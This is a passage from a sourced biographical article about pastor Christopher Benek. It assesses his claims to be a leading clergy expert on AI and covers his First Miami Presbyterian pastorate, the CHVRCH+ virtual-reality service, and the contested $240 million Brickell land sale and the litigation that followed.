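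DeLashmutt blamed two mistakes. "Technological essentialism" is the belief that technology has a fixed nature, so it must keep improving life, or keep damaging it, whatever people decide. "Cybernetic totalism", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, is the belief that computing provides the best way to understand oneself and the world. DeLashmutt discussed Kurzweil as a chief example. In the thesis, DeLashmutt proposed a "theology of technology" instead, which begins with the Christian message about Christ and uses it to judge whether a technology is appropriate, taking into account the care that people owe each other.

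By these definitions, most of Benek's work is a theology of technology. He begins with Christ's redemption, and he came to rank the formation of virtue above a technological cure for death. The keynote is closer to what DeLashmutt criticised, because in it Benek concluded that even the final state of the world will be technological. Describing sin as a computer virus is harmless as an illustration, but the claim that reality is technology resembles cybernetic totalism. Benek could reply that this technology belongs to God and so points beyond itself. That reply is a good answer to the charge of inauthenticity, but it does not show that computing is the right model for everything else.

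There is no sign that Benek took the word from DeLashmutt. The thesis notes that theorists already liked compounds such as "techno-science" and "techno-culture", and Benek could easily have coined another.

### The claim to be the leading clergy expert on AI

The Future Christian Podcast's notes also call Benek "the lead clergy expert regarding Artificial Intelligence in the world". Three years earlier, in its March 2018 report on Hawking's death, The Christian Post had introduced him as a "leading clergy expert on artificial intelligence and global emerging tech and theology". The podcast notes contain nearly the same awkward phrase, "global emerging tech & theology expert", so the two descriptions very probably share a source. The Christian Post also published Benek's columns, so its description is weak independent evidence. Its wording was still more modest than the podcast's, since it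 allowed for other leading experts.

Benek's credentials better support the modest version. Benek completed a doctoral project on technology and theology before most pastors had given AI much thought, and has written and spoken about the subject for more than a decade. But the doctorate was a professional degree for clergy, and Benek's known writing is mainly columns and essays for general readers. In the keynote, Benek mentioned contributing an afterword to a forthcoming book on how churches can sustain themselves. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile says Benek has defended the redemption argument at academic conferences, but names none. A limited search found no journal article or academic book by Benek.

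The advisory work is equally hard to check. In early 2018 Benek would not name the foreign government that had supposedly received advice on AI safety, and the keynote refers only to "politicians and leaders around the world". In 2026 Saint Michael said that Benek had advised companies, policymakers and governments, also without naming any. Confidentiality may explain some of this, but outsiders cannot judge how important the advice was without knowing what it was and who received it.

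The claim to be first in the world also requires a comparison with other clergy, and the podcast notes do not include one. An obvious candidate is Anne Foerst, a Lutheran minister who worked with robotics researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DeLashmutt's thesis discussed her ideas in 2006, nine years before the Gizmodo interview.

Scholars of religion seem to have written little about Benek. Insights grouped him with "theological scholars" who are open to treating autonomous AI much like human beings, but it based this on the Gizmodo quotation. The clearest sign of academic interest is a podcast interview with Benek, released at Christmas 2018, by James McGrath, a New Testament scholar at Butler University. Istvan had quoted McGrath's essay on robots and religion in the same Gizmodo article. McGrath's post about the episode, Patheos' *ReligionProf Podcast with Christopher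 Benek* (2018), calls Benek "a leading figure in the Christian Transhumanist movement". That description is much easier to support, because Benek had chaired the movement's association.

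## Pastor of First Miami Presbyterian Church since 2018

First Miami Presbyterian Church stands on about three acres beside Biscayne Bay, in Miami's Brickell financial district. Its congregation, the oldest in the city, first met in a tent in 1896. The city commissioned a study of the site before protecting it as historic in 2003. *First Presbyterian Church Designation Report*, by Ellen Uguccioni and Eaton, dates the present building to 1949 and gives its capacity as 1,200. By the time Benek arrived, the congregation was far too small for the building and faced a very large tax bill, but it owned some of the most valuable land in Miami.

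### Membership and the tax bill

Most of the decline in membership happened long before Benek arrived. Uguccioni and Eaton, writing in about 2002, reported that membership had dropped from 1,400 to about 130 in 15 years, and they considered the building's long-term future uncertain. Their bibliography includes a 1983 newspaper article about a possible sale of the Brickell site, so the idea of selling was nearly 40 years old when Benek took it up.

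The church had also quarrelled with its presbytery, the regional council that oversees it. *Presbytery assumes governance of First Presbyterian in Miami* (Adams, 2000) reports that the pastor resigned after a bitter year-long struggle and that the presbytery took over the duties of the elected elders in July 2000.

Benek succeeded Christopher Atwood, who came in 2011. The two are easy to confuse because they share a first name and both have spoken at "pub theology" evenings. Whitworth University's *Whitworth couple revitalizing historic Miami church* (2018), a magazine profile of two of its graduates, credits Atwood with a remarkable recovery at the church. Its figures are much higher than the one in the Miami Herald's *Worshipers rally opposition to Miami church ‘biblical’ land deal for high-rise condos* (2021).

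| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | 1,400 members | Uguccioni and Eaton |
| About 2002 | About 130 members | Uguccioni and Eaton |
| 2011 | 10 people at weekly worship | Whitworth University |
| 2018 | 250 members, 400 people at worship | Whitworth University |
| About 2020 | Membership "nearly doubled" in a year | The Christian Post, probably from Benek |
| 2021 | 150 members | Miami Herald |

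The membership figures since 2018 are hard to reconcile. If membership had nearly doubled from 250, the church would have had almost 500 members, not 150. The figures are consistent only if many people left around the time Atwood did and membership then partly recovered under Benek. The 2021 figure is the most credible, because about 110 people voted at a church meeting that October.

The church received a tax bill in 2018 after the county property appraiser decided that it had broken the terms of its religious exemption by leasing part of its grounds to a for-profit school and to food trucks. The Miami Herald's *The ‘ultimate nightmare scenario’ for this historic Miami church* put the total at $7.1 million. This included a lien (a legal claim on the property) of $6.5 million for the years 2009 to 2017, including interest and fines.

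The church sued, arguing that the appraiser had targeted it because its land was so valuable, according to The Real Deal's *Miami church faces $7.1M property tax bill* (2018). But Franklin Zemel, a lawyer not involved in the case, said in The Christian Post's *Miami’s oldest congregation faces $6.5 million tax lien* that the county did not seem to be acting in a mean or arbitrary way.

Atwood was still speaking for the church in that article, which probably dates from December 2018, so if Benek became pastor in 2018, it was probably at the very end of the year. He was almost certainly preaching there by Easter 2019. The presbytery also took control of the church in 2018, and it is unclear whether the members elected Benek in the usual way or the presbytery appointed him.

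The latest dated report to name Benek as pastor is *Residents face off against Miami's oldest church in battle over more concrete*, published by the Miami public radio station WLRN in April 2025. He probably still holds the post, but local coverage of the church in August 2026 names neither him nor a successor.

In October 2021, the Miami Herald's *First Miami Presbyterian wins massive cut in tax bill* reported that a clarification of state law had reduced the church's tax bill from $6.5 million to $807,000. A few months later, the county was still waiting for a final court order. Even so, by the time members voted on selling the land, the debt was no longer the strongest reason to sell, though the church still faced the cost of maintaining a large old building with few members.

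### CoCreators and CHVRCH+

Benek also ran a technology nonprofit, the CoCreators Network, usually called CoCreators. *CHVRCH+ launched thanks to '1001' grant*, Seebeck's article for the denomination's news service, described him as the nonprofit's founding pastor and chief executive. CoCreators was a "validated ministry" of the presbytery, meaning the presbytery recognised it as suitable work for a minister outside a congregation. Its motto, "Better People, Better Tech, Better World", is close to Benek's claim in the 2019 keynote that virtuous technology needs virtuous makers.

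First Miami's main known project was CHVRCH+, pronounced "Church Plus", a virtual-reality worship service that people would attend by headset in a digital replica of the church building. Benek told Seebeck that the idea went back to his doctorate at Pittsburgh. The PC(USA)'s "1001" programme, which supports new worshipping communities, funded the project.

In an interview with The Christian Post shortly before the launch, Benek called the service an addition to the physical church, not a replacement. Brickell is very densely populated, and the pandemic had shown that people needed a church they could reach from home. He also hoped to reach gamers and some of the 3.5 billion people then online. He answered doubts that worship could happen in a simulation by saying that Christ's authority covers digital places as well as physical ones, and that it is prideful to assume people can experience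 God in only one way.

This answers the objection that God is absent from virtual reality. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks Christians need to be physically together, for example to share bread and wine at communion. Calling the service an addition avoids that problem only for people who also attend in person.

Benek said the congregation was very enthusiastic. As evidence of demand, he described a long line of people who wanted to talk about technology after an Easter sermon on AI, and said membership began to grow that day. This is weak evidence, because Easter services attract visitors in most churches and people join for many reasons.

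Cary Tolley, a lawyer who also led the opposition to the land sale, made the clearest objection from inside the congregation. In the Commercial Observer's *South Florida Churches Find a Higher Calling As Property Values Ascend*, Tolley said that Benek was "not a big believer in the importance of in-person worship" and thought a church could do everything over the internet. That is unfair to what Benek had said about CHVRCH+. But Tolley spoke after the pandemic had kept First Miami's worship online for about two years, and a member might reasonably have wanted more emphasis on meeting in person by then. Benek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

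It is unclear whether CHVRCH+ still runs. Seebeck reported its launch, but no attendance figures or later accounts of its services are available, and coverage of First Miami in 2025 and 2026 is about land.

Benek also presented CHVRCH+ as a way for churches to increase online giving before their members lost their jobs to automation. His bleakest forecast is that the American church could be extinct by 2030, whereas in the 2019 keynote he expected half of it to be gone by then. Extinction now looks very unlikely, because 2030 is little more than three years away and the United States still has hundreds of thousands of congregations.

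### The $240 million plan

In the keynote, Benek had urged churches to stop depending on offerings, which First Miami could do by selling land. In October 2021 its leaders asked members to approve the sale of about two acres behind the sanctuary to the developer 13th Floor Investments, which Key International later joined. The sanctuary would stay, but a condominium tower would replace the parking lot, the fellowship hall and the building used by Key Point Christian Academy, an elementary and middle school.

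The price was $240 million "in cash and value", and only a fifth of it was immediate cash. According to a slide that the Miami Herald obtained, the church would receive:

- $48 million in cash at once
- 15 percent of condominium sales, which the slide estimated at $125 million
- roughly 90,000 square feet inside the tower for the church's own use, along with a small park and parking for 148 cars
- a percentage of sales at a ground-floor restaurant

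The first two items come to $173 million, so the other $67 million must come from the space, the parking, the park and the restaurant share. Most of the value therefore depended on the developers finishing the tower and selling the apartments.

Benek used a biblical parable to argue for the sale, saying, "This property is a talent that needs to be dug up." In the parable of the talents, a master entrusts money to three servants and condemns the one who buries his share instead of using it. The parable supports making use of the land, but it doesn't help members judge whether the sale was a good deal.

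Several members had doubts about that. Scott Shuffield wrote to other members that they had too little information and only two weeks' notice, when the bylaws required three. Shuffield also pointed out that the church had no elected session, the body that normally governs a congregation. Amy Shipley said leaders had unveiled the plan at a Zoom meeting a few days earlier without circulating any materials. Benek replied that the church could negotiate the terms after a vote in favour, and that members should discuss the matter among themselves rather than through the media.

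The church had no session, so the presbytery was doing the session's job. The same council was therefore in effect both proposing and approving the sale, which left the members' vote as the main independent check.

The church voted on the condo deal over Zoom on Sunday 17 October 2021, in a two-hour meeting that Benek moderated. The Miami Herald's *First Miami Presbyterian voted on a deal for an 80-story Brickell condo* reported the result as 68 to 42 in favour. Supporters thought the church would be foolish to pass up the chance to expand. One opponent, Austin Ericson, argued that the church would lose nothing by waiting a month or two.

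Nearly a year later, the same newspaper reported the count as 52 to 31 without explaining the change. The first count is probably more reliable because the newspaper published it on the day, but officials may have removed some votes afterwards. Either way, about 62 percent of voters supported the sale.

### Tolley's complaint

That October, Tolley filed a formal complaint asking the Synod of South Atlantic, the council above the presbytery, to annul the vote. In mid-November the synod granted a stay, which stopped the church's talks with the developers. San Juan (2021) reported in *The 80-story condo deal can wait* that three synod representatives found reason to believe the vote was invalid. They thought the church had given too little notice and exceeded its authority by meeting over Zoom. The finding was preliminary, made before a full hearing.

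In early 2022 the synod's judicial commission, a church court, ruled 6–2 that Tolley was entitled to bring the complaint. It left the validity of the vote for a later hearing. Tolley wanted a second vote and hoped the developers would agree to a smaller tower, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami church wants to close $240M Brickell land sale*. The presbytery's leader, Daris Bultena, still wanted to complete the sale and called it a "historic partnership".

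Tolley lost at the later stage and appealed to the General Assembly's judicial commission, the highest court in the PC(USA). In September 2022, the commission also ruled for the church. In the Miami Herald's *Miami Presbyterian church gets blessing to sell Brickell land*, Tolley said the decision did not account for members who might have had technical trouble joining the online vote. Benek said the project would give the congregation modern facilities and the resources to serve Brickell "in perpetuity".

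Tolley had some success in the case, and claimed that it set a precedent allowing members to bring complaints even when a presbytery runs their church. The full case title, given in the PC(USA)'s *226-01,GAPJC Remedial Case Cary Tolley, Appellant/Cross-Appellee v. Presbytery of Tropical Florida* (2024), names the presbytery as "acting as Session of First Miami".

By early 2023 the developers were under contract. Echikson, in *13th Floor Under Contract To Buy Historic Brickell Church*, found that the document filed with the county did not disclose the exact terms. Florida YIMBY's *Developers Advance Plans For Iconic 80-Story Condo Tower* (2023) reported that one condition requires the developers to hand over the new church space once the building is substantially complete. The members had voted before a binding financial agreement existed, and outsiders still cannot tell how closely the contract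 follows the 2021 slide.

Tolley's greatest fear was that after construction, "the church will close, and the condo will be all that's left." Other current and former members asked whether the money would stay in Brickell or go to the presbytery. PC(USA) congregations hold their property in trust for the denomination, so if First Miami closed, the presbytery would decide what to do with its assets.

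Benek answered the question about money in April 2025, in The Real Deal's *Brickell residents lose fight against 13th Floor, Key’s 80-story condo* (2025). He said the funds would stay with the Brickell church and some would pay for preserving it. "Money is ministry", he added, because it helps ministry move forward. He spoke to WLRN of "endowing the church" and said it would be there as long as the city was. An endowment would make closure for lack of money less likely, but it would not by itself bring in new members. Outsiders cannot check how firmly the funds are tied to the congregation without seeing the contract.

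### The neighbours and the city

The 2003 designation protected the whole property, including the school building and the parking lot. In July 2023 the church asked the city to limit the protection to the sanctuary. City preservation staff at first recommended refusing the request but suggested that the school and parking lot could be left out, according to Miami Today's *80-story condo can replace part of First Presbyterian Church* (2025). The preservation board gave final approval on 3 December 2024.

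The board also refused to let the condominium association of Icon Brickell 2, a neighbouring tower, take part as a formal party. The tower's roughly 1,300 residents feared traffic, construction dust and the loss of open space. The association appealed, but on 10 April 2025 the city commission voted 4 to 0 that the association had no legal standing.

Opponents also complained that they had been silenced. Benek admitted to The Real Deal that he had flagged a Change.org petition against the project, which had about 1,400 signatures before the site took it down. He said he flagged it because it contained many inaccuracies, but the article does not list them.

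The developers began selling apartments in June 2026 under the brand of Nobu, the hotel and restaurant company. *13th Floor, Key International launch sales of Nobu tower* (Kallergis, 2026) reports that they had more than $1 billion in reservations. If the church still has its 15 percent share, sales of $1 billion would bring it $150 million, more than the slide had estimated. But nearly five years after the vote, the church had not yet transferred the land. Construction could start by the second quarter of 2027 and take about four and a half years, so the new church space is unlikely to be ready before late 2031.

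In mid-July a city design board recommended the tower, by then planned at 75 storeys (Dinkova, *Miami design board swoons over OKO Lilli, 13th Floor’s Nobu condo towers*, 2026). The next day, 16 July, three judges unanimously ruled for the neighbours, throwing out both the preservation board's 2024 decision and the commission's 2025 decision. They found that Icon Brickell 2, about 160 feet from the church property, had a right to present evidence and question witnesses (Miami Today, *Neighbors back in game in Brickell First Presbyterian Church fight*, 2026).

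The ruling did not forbid the tower, and Florida YIMBY's *Court Orders New Historic Preservation Hearing For 619 Brickell By Nobu* (2026) reported that the project's other approvals still stood. But the preservation board must now hear the church's request again, with the neighbours taking part. If the board keeps the school and parking lot protected, the developers may be unable to build there and the sale could fall through. The city had until 17 August to challenge the ruling, and by the next day it had not confirmed whether it had.
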